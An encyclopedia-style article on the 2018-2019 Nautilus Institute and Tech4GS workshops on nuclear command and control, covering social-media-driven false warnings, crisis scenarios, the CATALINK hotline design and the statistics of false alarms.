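# The Nautilus Institute and Technology for Global Security Workshops on AI, Nuclear Command and Escalation

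## The two institutes, their workshops and how nuclear command systems work

In 2018 and 2019 the Nautilus Institute for Security and Sustainability, a research organisation, and Technology for Global Security (Tech4GS), a young Californian non-profit, brought experts together to ask how new technology could turn a crisis between nuclear-armed states into a nuclear war. They focused more on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) than on the weapons. NC3 consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures through which leaders detect an attack and order, or withhold, the use of nuclear weapons. Much of the American equipment dates from the Cold War and was still in use as social media, cyberattack, quantum computing and artificial intelligence (AI) emerged. Outsiders knew far less about the command systems of most other nuclear-armed states than about the American one.

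The main people behind the work were Peter Hayes of Nautilus, Philip Reiner of Tech4GS, and Deborah Gordon of the Preventive Defense Project, a group within Stanford University's Freeman Spogli Institute. They wrote the series' central document, *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (2019), with Binoy Kampmark of Nautilus. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation funded the three workshops in which Nautilus took part.

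| Date | Subject | Conveners |
|---|---|---|
| June 29, 2018 | AI and human decision-making | Tech4GS; Center for Global Security Research, Livermore |
| September 20–21, 2018 | Strategic effects of AI | The same two |
| October 10, 2018 | Social media and nuclear early warning | Nautilus; Tech4GS; Preventive Defense Project |
| January 22–23, 2019 | NC3 systems around the world | The same three |
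| October 21–22, 2019 | A crisis hotline for nuclear commanders | Nautilus; Tech4GS; Stanley Center for Peace and Security |

Tech4GS ran the two AI meetings as a separate strand, with a policy centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. The June meeting was the first of a series and drew academics, research scientists, venture capitalists and people from industry and civil society, according to Technology for Global Security's *Roundtable Discussion* (2018). *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (Gasser, Loss and Reddie, 2018) gives the September meeting's central question as whether the US government should adjust its approach to nuclear deterrence and strategic stability. Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first, even in a crisis.

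The last workshop grew out of the one before it. In January 2019 Eric Grosse, a former vice president for security and privacy engineering at Google, proposed a very simple hotline between nuclear commanders. That October, participants developed his idea into a design called CATALINK. *Last Chance* (2020), by the Nautilus Institute, the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, and Technology for Global Security, describes a small device for each leader, built with open-source hardware and software that every government could inspect, and a network meant to work without power, mobile telephones or the internet. The organisers estimated that a first prototype of the device would cost 10 to 12 million dollars over a year. They dated the workshop series from October 2018 to October 2019, so the May 2020 report covers the October 2019 workshop rather than a later one.

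Two months after that report, on July 30, 2020, Tech4GS relaunched under a new name, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). IST's announcement, *We Are Shedding Our Startup Skin* (2020), gives as reasons its growth and a 2019 consultation in which partners had asked for trusted venues, experts other than "the usual suspects" and follow-through. Its website now credits some of the 2018 work to IST. Its accounts of when it was founded differ. The 2020 announcement puts the start four years earlier, while a press release from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) gives 2017. Reiner is its chief executive. In September 2026 IST placed its nuclear work, including CATALINK, which it still described as a blueprint after six years, in a new Perry-Shultz Center for Technology & Strategic Stability.

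The Nautilus workshops all met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. This made it easier for serving and retired officers to talk, but readers of the reports often cannot tell whether an alarming remark was based on experience of running a warning centre or only on reading. The size of the January 2019 meeting is also uncertain, because Hayes and colleagues mention fifty experts in their introduction and about 30, plus observers, in an appendix. The essays that followed, of which the conveners planned 29, are easier to assess because they are signed.

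### From sensor to launch order

An early warning system consists of the satellites, radars and assessment centres that report whether a missile attack is under way. The United States built its system in stages. In 1957 it and Canada finished a line of 57 Arctic radars to watch for Soviet bombers. That same year the Soviet Union developed a missile that could reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes, and those radars could not detect it. The United States added new radars in 1961 and infrared satellites in the 1970s. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer for IST by Cortino and Murphy (2026), traces this history and describes how the system works today.

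The first sign of a missile attack is heat from the engines, which infrared sensors on satellites in high orbit detect within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland take over tracking in the middle of the missile's flight. Both streams of data go to assessment centres, where staff judge whether the data show an attack, a possible attack or no attack.

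If the staff judge the threat to be real, the alert passes to the national military command. Its main centre, in the Pentagon, serves the president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Advisers brief the president, who alone can authorise nuclear use. Hayes and colleagues note that officers who receive the order might disobey it at their own legal risk, but they have no veto. The order then goes out as a coded emergency message to missile silos, bombers and submarines. US Strategic Command's headquarters in Omaha, Nebraska, can send it, and so can aircraft that serve as command posts in case an attack destroys the centres on the ground. Land lines, undersea cables, radio and satellites carry the messages.

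Counts of the parts in this machinery vary. An Air Force general cited 107 systems in 2017. Papers at the January 2019 workshop gave 109 and 160, and participants in October 2019 heard that there were more than 200, of which only 102 were publicly known. Cortino and Murphy refer to over 250 components. Some of the variation must come from secrecy and some from different definitions of a "system", but by any of these counts the machinery is a patchwork that grew over decades without a single design.

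### Always and never

NC3 has to ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders a launch and never go off without that order, whether through accident, theft or a disobedient crew. Specialists call measures that serve the first requirement positive control and those that serve the second negative control. The two conflict. If only leaders in the capital hold the code needed to launch, a rogue crew can't fire its weapons, but neither can a loyal crew if the capital is destroyed. Giving the code to commanders in the field solves that problem but brings back the risk of an unauthorized launch.

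South Africa, which built a few nuclear weapons and later dismantled them, is an unusually well-documented case. Hayes and colleagues write that no single government body could assemble a weapon. The president's order had to pass through two ministers to the heads of the atomic energy corporation and the defence force, with codes at each level. Even then, the air force base that held the finished weapon had to wait for another instruction from the president. The report classes this last step as positive control, though it was clearly also another barrier to use.

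The workshops treated NC3 as a cause of war as well as a safeguard against it. A command system that can survive an attack discourages a first strike because it makes retaliation certain. If the system looks fragile, an enemy may strike first in the hope of destroying it and escaping retaliation, and its owner, knowing this, has reason to fire early.

### The minutes available

Missile flight times limit how much warning an early warning system can give. *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (Nautilus Institute, Preventive Defense Project, and Technology for Global Security 2019), the report of the October 2018 workshop, puts the first nuclear explosions as little as 10 to 15 minutes after launch if the missiles come from submarines offshore or from nearby bases, and up to 30 minutes after launch at long range. Before a response can be ordered, satellites have to detect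 the launch, radars have to confirm it, staff have to assess it and alert the national command, and the president has to be briefed and decide. Together these steps take at least 13 minutes and more probably 15. Ordering and launching a response takes another four to eight minutes.

Subtracting those last minutes from the flight time gives the latest moment a president could decide and still have the response launched before the first explosion.

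| First explosion | Latest moment to decide | Compared with a decision at minute 13 to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 30 | Minute 22 to 26 | 7 to 13 minutes to spare |
| Minute 15 | Minute 7 to 11 | 2 to 8 minutes too late |
| Minute 10 | Minute 2 to 6 | 7 to 13 minutes too late |

So in the most favourable case, a president would have some 7 to 13 minutes to question the warning, call Moscow or wait for a second radar pass. The conveners give their timings as minimums, so the real margin could well be smaller. If the missiles are launched from close by, there is no margin, and the response cannot be launched before the first explosions.

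These sums matter most under a policy of launch under attack, which means firing nuclear forces after warning of an attack but before the incoming weapons destroy them. The conveners describe a president who is under "tremendous pressure" to fire or risk losing most of the force, and who might launch a nuclear strike in response to a few missiles of unknown origin and payload, or to a false alarm. This description fits missiles in silos better than submarines at sea, which an attacker would first have to find.

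*Last Chance* records the view of Paul K. Davis, who wrote one of the workshop essays, that this haste is more a policy choice than a technical necessity. He argued that states could give up postures that depend on firing on warning, and could agree with one another to do so. But a president who waits must trust the command system to work after the explosions, and Cortino and Murphy report that experts frequently question whether its communication links would survive. Fragile communications therefore put more pressure on a president to decide quickly than the missiles' flight time does.

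### False alarms and the two-sensor check

Warning staff deal with far more false positives (warnings of attack when there is no attack) than the famous near misses suggest. During the Cold War, the United States called a "missile display conference" whenever a sensor picked up a possible launch or something unusual. According to *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems*, there were 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, almost three a week.

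None of them led to a launch, so the figure can serve as evidence that the filter worked, but it also shows how often people had to make it work. The conveners had no current data but thought the rate had probably risen, because today's sensors detect missile launches somewhere in the world almost every day, along with sunlight reflected off clouds, industrial explosions and debris falling out of orbit. That is a reasonable guess about the volume of signals, but whether more signals mean more serious alarms depends on how well staff and software sort them, and the report gives no numbers on that.

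The main defence against false alarms is to require agreement between two kinds of sensor, a rule known as dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines, while radars detect radio waves bouncing off the missile. Sunlight on a cloud may trigger a satellite's infrared detector but will not show up on radar, and a flock of birds or a radar fault will not produce the heat that a satellite detects. A warning from both is therefore much more likely to be real than a warning from only one.

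This holds only as long as the two channels are independent, and they have not always been. Computer chips and communications hardware shared by both channels have failed and disabled the cross-check. Operators have mistakenly run exercise tapes of a missile attack, and national commanders have received the alert as if it were genuine. At the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, one such tape, in a radar, showed a missile threat from Cuba just as a real Soviet satellite was passing overhead, so the false reading and the true one seemed to confirm each other. In each case the error arose after the sensors had collected their data, where a second kind of sensor gives no protection.

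Time is also a limit. If two independent systems raise alarms together, staff who resolve them one after the other can use up the minutes needed for a decision. Adding sensors does not clearly help, since each brings its own errors and more data to sort. Silence is not reassuring either, because a satellite that stops reporting may have broken down or may have been the first target of an attack.

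### Nine, fourteen or fifteen systems

The United States has the most mature and most studied warning system. Hayes opened the January 2019 workshop by arguing that the American system alone was too narrow a base for study, because command systems with different designs would have to interact in a crisis. He counted the nine states that have nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) and the five NATO members that have a part in delivering American nuclear bombs (Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey), which makes fourteen systems in operation. South Africa's dismantled system brings the number of cases to fifteen, and the workshop covered ten of them.

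The five NATO systems differ from the other nine because they have no independent authority to launch nuclear weapons, so a count of only such authorities comes to nine. In Turkey, Hayes and colleagues explain, the United States keeps control of the bombs, while Turkey is responsible for the air bases and related facilities. A host in that position still has communications, guards and procedures that could fail.

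The nine nuclear-armed states also differ widely from one another. Some have a few satellites with limited coverage and a handful of radars, so the two-sensor check is weaker or missing. Leaders in India and Pakistan have even less time to decide than an American president. North Korea has no long-range sensors, and the conveners of the October 2018 workshop thought its first warning of approaching missiles or bombers might come from Twitter or Facebook.

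## The October 2018 workshop on social media and false warnings of attack

In the second half of 2017, while the United States and North Korea threatened each other with nuclear war, false or misleading signs of an attack spread online several times. Six such incidents in the Asia-Pacific, which Hayes (2019) lists in *Social Media Arrives on the Nuclear Stage*, prompted the workshop.

| Date | Place | What happened |
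|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Guam | An accidental "civil danger warning" alarmed residents |
| September 2017 | South Korea | American military families received fake orders to leave the country |
| November 2017 | United States | Strategic Command tweeted an error-filled article about American nuclear weapons |
| December 2017 | California | The military postponed an announced Minuteman missile test and launched a Trident missile unannounced on the same day |
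| January 13, 2018 | Hawaii | An alert warned residents of an incoming ballistic missile |
| January 16, 2018 | Japan | Public television sent out a mistaken alert of a North Korean missile |

In Guam, Hawaii and Japan, the alarm began with an official alert or a broadcaster and then spread on social media. The other three incidents concerned signs that the United States might be preparing to attack North Korea. In *Reducing the Risk That Social Media Storms Trigger Nuclear War*, an essay published less than three weeks after the Hawaii alert, Hayes (2018) thought the fake evacuation order more dangerous than the public scares. North Korean analysts probably treat the departure of American civilians as a sign that an attack is coming, and they have few other sources to check it against. The United States, by contrast, can check alarming posts against its satellite and radar data and dismiss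 them.

US Forces Korea denied issuing the evacuation order, and the story died down quickly. But Hayes did not expect denials to work every time. An analyst who sees thousands of accounts insisting that no attack is under way may wonder who organised them. If some posts report an attack and others deny it, he may take the reports as honest and the denials as part of the attacker's deception.

### The working hypothesis

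The Nautilus Institute, Preventive Defense Project, and Technology for Global Security assumed that no commander would order a launch because of social media posts alone, but that posts might affect an assessment when sensor data and intelligence were already ambiguous. They might change it from "no attack" to "possible attack", or from "possible attack" to "attack underway". The conveners said that this hypothesis "may not be sound" and that they had adopted it to simplify the discussion.

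The hypothesis is a sensible starting point. Strategic Command's operations room already displayed Twitter feeds beside missile tracks, although the conveners did not know what part the feeds played in assessing threats. But two of the dangers the conveners describe don't fit the hypothesis well. A leader who reads posts on his own phone might overrule a warning system that is working correctly, which would be much more than a marginal effect. Posts can also make restraint politically damaging at home, so that a government takes provocative steps days before any sensor raises an alarm.

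The workshop drew its evidence that small groups can do harm online from other fields, including campaigns against vaccination and the harassment of Jewish journalists. Brittan Heller found that 1,631 Twitter accounts had sent more than two-thirds of the anti-Semitic tweets aimed at journalists. The conveners called it "unavoidable" that someone may start to use social media to provoke a nuclear attack, and that such campaigns will reach some of the people who assess warnings. It is plausible that the campaigns would reach warning officers, but these officers would be harder to persuade than a worried parent reading about vaccines, because they have training, colleagues and radar data.

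*Mean Tweets*, research presented at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives some reason to doubt the premise. According to its initial findings, social media is less escalatory than the press and think tanks often suggest, because people interpret messages through views they already hold. Most tweets are "cheap talk", though they can affect decisions under certain conditions. A Stanley Center brief on the same question noted that leaders had not yet faced a high-stakes security crisis in this media environment, so neither view had much direct evidence.

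### How the teams built their stories

The participants split into small groups, and each group developed a ready-made crisis set in 2021. Every story had to contain a conflict between nuclear-armed states and a social media event that either set off a warning system or led commanders to stand down. The groups could add background noise, hard choices for leaders and a "wild card", an unexpected shock. Each group then designed a circuit breaker, the workshop's term for a measure that interrupts false or inflammatory information before it leads to a nuclear launch. The authors revised the stories after the meeting.

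The instructions required every story to include social media, so its presence in all four is not evidence that it is likely to cause nuclear war. The stories can show how a false report might matter and where a remedy would come too late, but they contain no probabilities. They also combine several unlikely events. In the Korean story, a heat wave has killed 100 million people and Japan has at least 20 nuclear weapons. Each added condition makes the sequence less likely, even if one step, such as a fake evacuation order, has actually happened.

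### The United States and North Korea

In a hypothetical crisis, South Korean marines mistakenly shoot down an Asiana airliner arriving from San Francisco. Some people post that it was a United Airlines plane, since the two companies share the route, and news outlets repeat the mistake. Acting on faulty intelligence that North Korea was responsible, South Korea attacks North Korean aircraft in retaliation. Kim Jong Un, who had supposedly given up most of his key warheads and missile facilities, announces that he will deploy ten hidden launchers with nuclear-armed long-range missiles. The US president sends an alert to every American mobile phone. Then millions of accounts repeat an official-looking order for American and allied civilians to leave the Korean peninsula, and nobody can trace its source.

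The worst mistake in this chain is South Korea's retaliation, which results from bad intelligence. The false evacuation order comes later, when both sides are already on alert, the situation the working hypothesis identifies as dangerous. In the team's wild card, the US government has taken over all remaining news and social media, so Americans hear only official accounts, which makes a correction harder.

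The team proposed a three-sided fact-finding mission with joint press conferences, procedures agreed in advance between governments and the media, and civilians who would enter North Korea with humanitarian aid and act as human shields. A mission would need days to establish who shot down the airliner, while North Korea might react to the evacuation order within hours. Sending in civilians would take even longer and require North Korea's permission. Procedures agreed in advance are more promising. The quick denial in September 2017 shows that an official correction can stop such a rumour, at least when the two sides are not already fighting.

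### India and Pakistan

The second story covers a week in December. An offshoot of Islamic State announces on several platforms that insiders in Pakistan's air force have helped it steal two nuclear weapons and that it has moved them to two unnamed capitals. People begin to leave large cities in India, Britain and the United States. Terrorists then hijack a liquefied gas tanker, steer it towards the Indian port of Chennai and seize the control room of a nearby nuclear plant, using local people's posts to locate the security forces. Meanwhile, attacks by Kashmiri militants lead India to bomb bases inside Pakistan.

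An explosion, apparently of the tanker, damages the nuclear site. Soon after, sailors' posts to their families reveal that a Pakistani nuclear-armed submarine is preparing to leave port. India puts its air and missile forces on high alert, Pakistan does the same, and Pakistan's prime minister threatens nuclear reprisal in a tweet. The scenario's wild card is that volunteers mapping the seabed with underwater drones discover Indian nuclear submarines off Pakistan's coast.

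Some of the most dangerous information, such as the sailors' posts and the volunteers' discovery, would alarm an opponent because it is accurate, so a system for removing falsehoods would leave it up.

The team wanted social media companies to slow the flow of posts while letting approved policy and scientific accounts through, so that experts could establish what had happened. Governments would talk through back channels, and American and perhaps Chinese personnel would move into places where fighting might otherwise spread. The crisis lasts for days, which would leave time to try these measures. But the prime minister's threat comes from an official account of the kind an approved list might well include. The team accepted that the plan might fail, that one company acting alone would achieve little and that the companies would have to know whom to contact in government. At the time they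 did not, and a participant from a major platform said "we wouldn't even know who to call," according to IST's archive page on the workshop, *Nuclear Early Warning Systems and Social Media Storms*.

### NATO and Russia

After a global financial crisis, Russian forces move into Belarus and the United States speeds up its missile defences in Poland. Islamic State simultaneously spreads rumours that Russia is about to invade the Baltic states and that the Americans are about to attack the Russian fleet at Kaliningrad. Each rumour gives one side a reason to prepare, and the other side can see those preparations. The United States raises its alert level and Russia follows.

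Islamic State then sets off a small nuclear device in Syria without claiming responsibility. Suspicion falls on Washington and Moscow, partly because nobody is sure where the roughly 50 American nuclear bombs kept at Turkey's Incirlik air base are. Finally, the American early warning system shows incoming missiles, while unverified posts from Russia and Eastern Europe report nuclear missiles heading for American cities. President Putin has not answered the hotline, and the American president, who has minutes to decide, picks up his phone to tweet.

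This story matches the working hypothesis most closely of the four, since the posts appear to confirm what the sensors show. Whether they do depends on where they came from, because thousands of people repeating one rumour supply no more evidence than the first person did. The story leaves open whether the missiles exist, and the team's circuit breaker was a new international body that would find out and tell both presidents.

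### China, Taiwan and the United States

A new Taiwanese government declares independence on December 1, and within a day China orders a naval and air blockade. Taiwan fires missiles at Chinese ships and at the offshore islands where an invasion force is gathering. The United States sends destroyers, special forces and missile defences. Two weeks later an American underwater drone sinks a Chinese submarine that has come too close to an aircraft carrier. China disables the American destroyers and threatens to use nuclear weapons if anyone attacks its forces on the mainland. North Korea enters the conflict by firing on American ships.

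Social media then makes matters worse. Trolls working for the Chinese state denounce the Taiwanese as traitors, which puts pressure on moderates in the Communist Party and the army. A rumour also spreads from Hong Kong that the United States has put nuclear weapons back on Taiwan and that China is preparing a nuclear strike on those weapons and on American carriers. An hour later American analysts report that the rumour may have some basis, because they have detected fire orders and seen missile launchers moving into tunnels. They can't tell whether the missiles are nuclear, since China sends orders to nuclear and conventional units over the same system.

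In the story, the Americans have used AI analysis and close monitoring to track China's missile units. On that basis, they have positioned bombers along the edge of China's air defence zone, within range for nuclear cruise missiles. If the Americans launched a strike, the mobile launchers could not drive far before warheads exploded near them. Chinese commanders fear that AI has made an American first strike realistic, and they press to hit American forces in the western Pacific before it comes.

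Mobile launchers normally survive because an enemy can't find them in time. The mere possibility that the AI has changed this makes waiting look dangerous to the commanders, so they would face the same pressure to strike first even if its analysis were poor. Social media has little to do with this part of the chain of events. Without any posts, the bombers would still be in position and China's generals would still have a reason to fire early.

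An American satellite then detects two missiles leaving China, apparently bound for Okinawa and Guam, and radar can't confirm them for some minutes. Each leader tries to judge the other's intentions from poor information. President Xi's staff show him amateur radio operators' posts about American stealth bombers heading west. They also show him tweets in which the American president quotes the Bible, but they can't interpret them. Xi answers with a line from a Chinese classic about a surprise attack, and his generals take it as an order to occupy Taiwan. In Washington, the president asks for options for nuclear strikes on China and North Korea, although American land-based missiles would have to fly over Russia to reach them.

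The CIA reports that millions of people with smartphones live beneath the missiles' supposed path, yet none has posted about a launch. The satellite warning might be wrong, or Chinese censors might have removed the posts. In a more open country, the same silence would be useful evidence of a false alarm.

In the team's circuit breaker, China first shuts down hostile posts to show that it wants a way out, then sends a message through people the Americans may trust. The team's candidates include a retired senator from the president's home state, the Pope, and Jack Ma of Alibaba, who has Jeff Bezos's mobile number. These messengers would explain that the missiles are conventional and will fall in the sea, and that China will stand down its forces if Washington gets Taiwan's declaration reversed.

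This plan has serious weaknesses. The missiles could land within about 15 minutes, and a message passed from Xi to Ma to Bezos to the White House could easily take longer. The president would also have to trust the message, because nobody could check the warheads before they landed. The gesture of goodwill is ambiguous too. Hayes had warned eight months earlier that a sudden silence on social media might suggest that an attacker had cut off communications around its launch sites. The same assurance would be much more useful if Xi gave it before firing, over a channel that both governments already used.

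### A warning system independent of every state

The NATO–Russia team's proposed body would collect data from sensors and from millions of volunteers, who could use a phone app to report a launch or answer a question about what they had seen. Its staff would compare the reports and investigate further if, for example, a seismic signal coincided with several sightings of a missile trail. It would then send the same findings to the leaders of all the nuclear powers and publish the main ones on social media to calm the public. The team wanted military officers from the United States, Russia and perhaps other nuclear states to run the body, because they thought the UN Security Council was too tarnished to do so. They limited it to supplying information so that it would be harder to corrupt.

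The idea goes back to Hayes's essay of February 2018, which proposed an impartial global system that nuclear-armed states could use to check both social media and their own sensors. Hayes suggested that it could draw on seismic monitors, video of launch sites, small private satellites, the sensors of states without nuclear weapons and trained observers in cities. He credited the nuclear-weapons expert Bruce Blair with the idea of opening the US–Russian risk reduction centres to more countries. Hayes wrote only that such a system "may be useful", but eleven months later the conveners called an independent source of this kind "the only sure-fire way" to overcome the effect of social media on warning. In between, a team at a workshop that Hayes's institute had helped to organise had proposed much the same thing, but that is weak evidence for a much stronger claim.

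A leader might not trust the body. Its findings would matter most when they contradicted a president's own warning staff, but he would then have to believe an organisation partly run by officers of the country that might be attacking him. North Korea would gain most from the body but could do little to check what it received, while the United States would gain least because it has the best sensors. Sharing raw data as well as conclusions would help build trust, as would years of accurate reports in peacetime.

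The conveners asked whether a third party could provide the "real-time status of nuclear forces". If that status included the positions of mobile launchers, reporting it would expose weapons that deter a first strike because they are hard to find. It would also recreate the fear that drives the Chinese generals in the Taiwan story. A third party that reported only launches would avoid this problem.

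Speed is a separate difficulty, because a president would have only minutes to question a warning, and sometimes none. Participants heard about two systems that are fast enough. ShakeAlert detects earthquakes automatically and warns people within about 15 seconds, and Hala Systems gives Syrian civilians a few minutes' notice of air raids. Both tell people to take cover, which does little harm if the warning is mistaken. The proposed body would often have the harder job of assuring a president that no missile is coming. It would need reliable coverage of every launch site, including submarines in mid-ocean, where no volunteers could phone in reports. Automatic sensors might report in time, but a second round of human investigation probably would not. If the body relied heavily on public reports, the people who flood social media with false sightings could also flood its app.

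The conveners also listed several older measures, including lower alert levels, storing warheads apart from their missiles and a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. These would reduce the pressure to launch quickly whatever the source of a false report, and would not require leaders to trust a new organisation during a crisis.

### From the workshop to CATALINK

In all four stories the teams fell back on direct contact between leaders, or between people the leaders trusted. CATALINK, the hotline that grew out of the 2019 workshops, addresses that need. It carries messages but does not monitor missiles, so it would not do the independent body's job. *Last Chance*, the 2020 report on its design, mentions as models two arrangements closer to that body, a US–Russian centre for exchanging launch data and the network of 321 stations that monitors nuclear tests.

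CATALINK has three parts. The leader's device, the Puck, encrypts a short text, and the Broker chooses a route for it. The third part, ROCCS, is a permanently active mesh network, whose many linked relays can pass messages around any that fail. Messages can also travel over existing networks. Two leaders can communicate only if their governments have already exchanged encryption keys in person. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*, IST supplies only the design and a proof of concept. Each state would build its own devices with parts from suppliers it trusts. That is a good answer to the fear that a foreign hotline might contain a hidden weakness. The proposed warning body has no equivalent protection, since its members would have to rely on shared data.

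The system is slow for a crisis that lasts minutes. *Last Chance* estimates that starting the Puck, writing a message, sending it and having the recipient read it would take roughly 10 minutes, provided someone is ready at the other end. A question and an answer could therefore take 20 minutes, longer than a president would have after a warning of attack. Writing and translating messages in advance would shorten this. CATALINK looks more useful in the days before a launch, when China could have announced where its missiles would fall, or afterwards, when leaders might try to stop a war that had begun.

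Better equipment also cannot make a leader answer. Putin's silence in the NATO–Russia story is a political problem, and participants in the October 2019 workshop accepted that technology would not create trust. IST's May 2025 report *Securing the Signal* lists a refusal to respond among the ways hotlines can fail, along with cyberattacks and deepfakes.

The 2020 plan was to launch the network within two years with the support of nine to fourteen states. In January 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) announced that it had secured Swiss and German support until 2027, and by 2026 it had published prototype code. IST and the European Leadership Network, a security policy group, have described the project as beyond the conceptual stage and ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate. According to IST's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026), the system can succeed only if most nuclear-armed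 states, and ideally all of them, support it. In May 2026 IST was still describing the training and confidence-building that would follow "once states express interest".

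## The January 2019 workshop on how nuclear command systems fail

Three months after the social media workshop, the same conveners held one on failures that begin inside nuclear command systems or in a war around them. Engineers, lawyers, historians, political scientists and people who had run NC3 met at Stanford's Hoover Institution. They covered ten national systems and looked for lessons in other networks that must keep working under strain, such as the electricity grid. Hayes and colleagues published their synthesis that May, and the signed essays followed.

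The conveners admitted that the discussion had been mostly about command and control and had not dealt with communications "in any depth". That is a large gap, because warnings, orders and corrections all have to travel over some link. Paul Bracken, a professor at Yale University, returned to the subject in *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* (2020), where he warned that attacking an enemy's communications raises the risk of uncontrolled escalation.

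### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers have traditionally treated safety as a matter of reliable parts, estimating how often each part fails and combining the figures. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, argued that this no longer works for systems that depend on software. The method assumes that a part behaves the same way on its own as in the whole system, and that engineers can study interactions between parts one pair at a time. Once many parts react to one another, every part can meet its specification while the system does something disastrous.

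The Mars Polar Lander crashed this way. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced a spurious signal, which was normal. The software was designed to treat that signal as a landing, so it shut down the engines. In a planned test, a Navy pilot ferrying missiles aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software selected a missile in a better position, which was live.

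Leveson's closest example to nuclear command comes from missile defence. In 2005 analysts looked for ways American interceptors might launch by accident, and published their findings using a fictional system. During routine tests, the control computer sent its commands to a simulator. If someone connected live interceptors, the computer took a moment to register the change, and a test command sent in that moment could reach the real launch station. The analysts found the problem by asking when each command would be dangerous, and what false picture of the situation might lead a person or a program to give it. Checking each part for faults would have missed the problem. Leveson developed this method herself and gives no figures for its success, but the example is still convincing.

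The workshop's main example of complexity in NC3 was the Family of Advanced Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals (FAB-T), communications terminals for American commanders that had to serve both nuclear and conventional operations. According to Hayes and colleagues, its developers wrote 1.3 million lines of code between 2002 and 2010, and Pentagon reviewers noted more than a hundred anomaly reports. A later Pentagon evaluation found that software problems had stopped terminals from receiving the emergency messages that carry nuclear orders, and that some messages had arrived corrupted. The conveners blamed the attempt to give every user every function through the same equipment.

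FAB-T shows how hard it is to get a large program right, though it doesn't illustrate Leveson's central point, since software that loses messages has failed. Testers caught these faults, but no peacetime test can reproduce a nuclear attack, so other faults might appear only during a real one.

Organisations can also hide faults from the people in charge. Bracken (2019), in *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World*, recalled that in 1961 the military assured the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that American nuclear forces were reliable, safe and secure. A junior assistant whom McNamara sent to check found widespread breaches of the rule that two people must act together, badly implemented warhead locks, and live tactical weapons moving freely near the Warsaw Pact border. Bracken thought it likely that leaders of newer nuclear states receive the same false assurance today, though he had no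 direct evidence, which secrecy would make hard to get. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, raised a similar worry that American methods for estimating the reliability of weapons and command procedures may give commanders false confidence.

### How simple a command system can be

Eric Grosse, whose hotline proposal led to CATALINK, wanted to make the most critical systems extremely simple. In *Security at Extreme Scales*, Grosse (2019) noted that Gmail and its associated products run on two billion lines of code and hold up reasonably well against skilled attackers because large teams keep finding and repairing weaknesses. Nuclear command offers no second chance to make repairs, so he wanted leaders' hotlines and launch communications to run on something closer to a Unix computer of the late 1970s, with so little code that sceptics could check all of it.

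Grosse thought the United States should help its adversaries build such systems too. A leader who fears that an enemy could hack or cut the link to his forces has a reason to hand launch decisions to officers in the field, which makes an accidental or rogue launch more likely. Other governments would not trust American assurances, so they would have to be able to inspect the design.

He acknowledged that the machines could not run most software, that operators would need special training, and that the market would be too small to attract a company. The code would have to change slowly enough for reviewers to keep up, yet quickly enough to close newly discovered security holes. He also expected sensors, and the programs that combine their data, to remain complicated, so simplicity would do more to protect an order than to prevent the false warning that might prompt it.

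Leveson doubted that leaders would give up enough functions to make the system truly simple. She preferred to remove unnecessary complexity and analyse the rest with better methods. According to the synthesis, officials have to make these choices when they first decide what a system must do, because it is probably too late by the time they are buying equipment.

### What an alarm proves

Even a sensor that works as designed will sometimes raise a false alarm, and people tend to underestimate how likely an alarm is to be false. Sam Savage, who wrote *The Flaw of Averages*, contributed a paper on the problem. Hayes and colleagues report that participants saw a demonstration of a "False Positives Calculator" and discussed this tendency. Their synthesis contains no worked example, so the figures below are hypothetical.

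Suppose staff check a sensor 100,000 times, and an attack is under way on 100 of those occasions. The sensor detects 99% of attacks, so it raises 99 correct alarms. It also gives a false alarm on 1% of the other 99,900 occasions, which adds 999. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, so an alarm means about a 9% chance of attack. Someone who has heard that the sensor is "99% accurate" could easily think an attack was almost certain.

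A second, independent sensor of the same quality would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms but only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so two alarms mean about a 91% chance of attack. If the sensors share a fault, so that whatever misleads one always misleads the other, the second alarm adds no information and the chance stays at 9%.

| Chance of attack before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms | After two alarms with a shared fault |
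|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99.9% | 92% |

On a calm day the chance of attack is surely far below 1 in 1,000. If it is one in a million, even two independent alarms raise it to only about 1%, which helps to explain why Cold War staff could dismiss so many alarms. In a crisis, leaders who already put the chance at 1 in 10 would put it at 92% after a single alarm. They would be right to take an alarm more seriously then, but their starting figure is a judgement based on intelligence, rumour and fear, and nobody can test it as engineers test a radar. Raising that figure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 has slightly more effect than adding a second independent sensor. The false posts that worried participants at the October 2018 workshop could therefore matter a great deal if they made leaders expect an attack before any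 alarm sounded.

One such shared fault occurred on November 9, 1979, when a false warning put American bomber and missile forces on full alert and sent the emergency command aircraft into the air (Kimball, *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, 2019). The warning came from software for simulating a Soviet attack, which had somehow entered the live warning system, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019).

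Designers can also deliberately weaken the two-sensor check in the hope of getting a clearer picture. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* warns that this could happen in China, where there is interest in merging data from different kinds of sensors.

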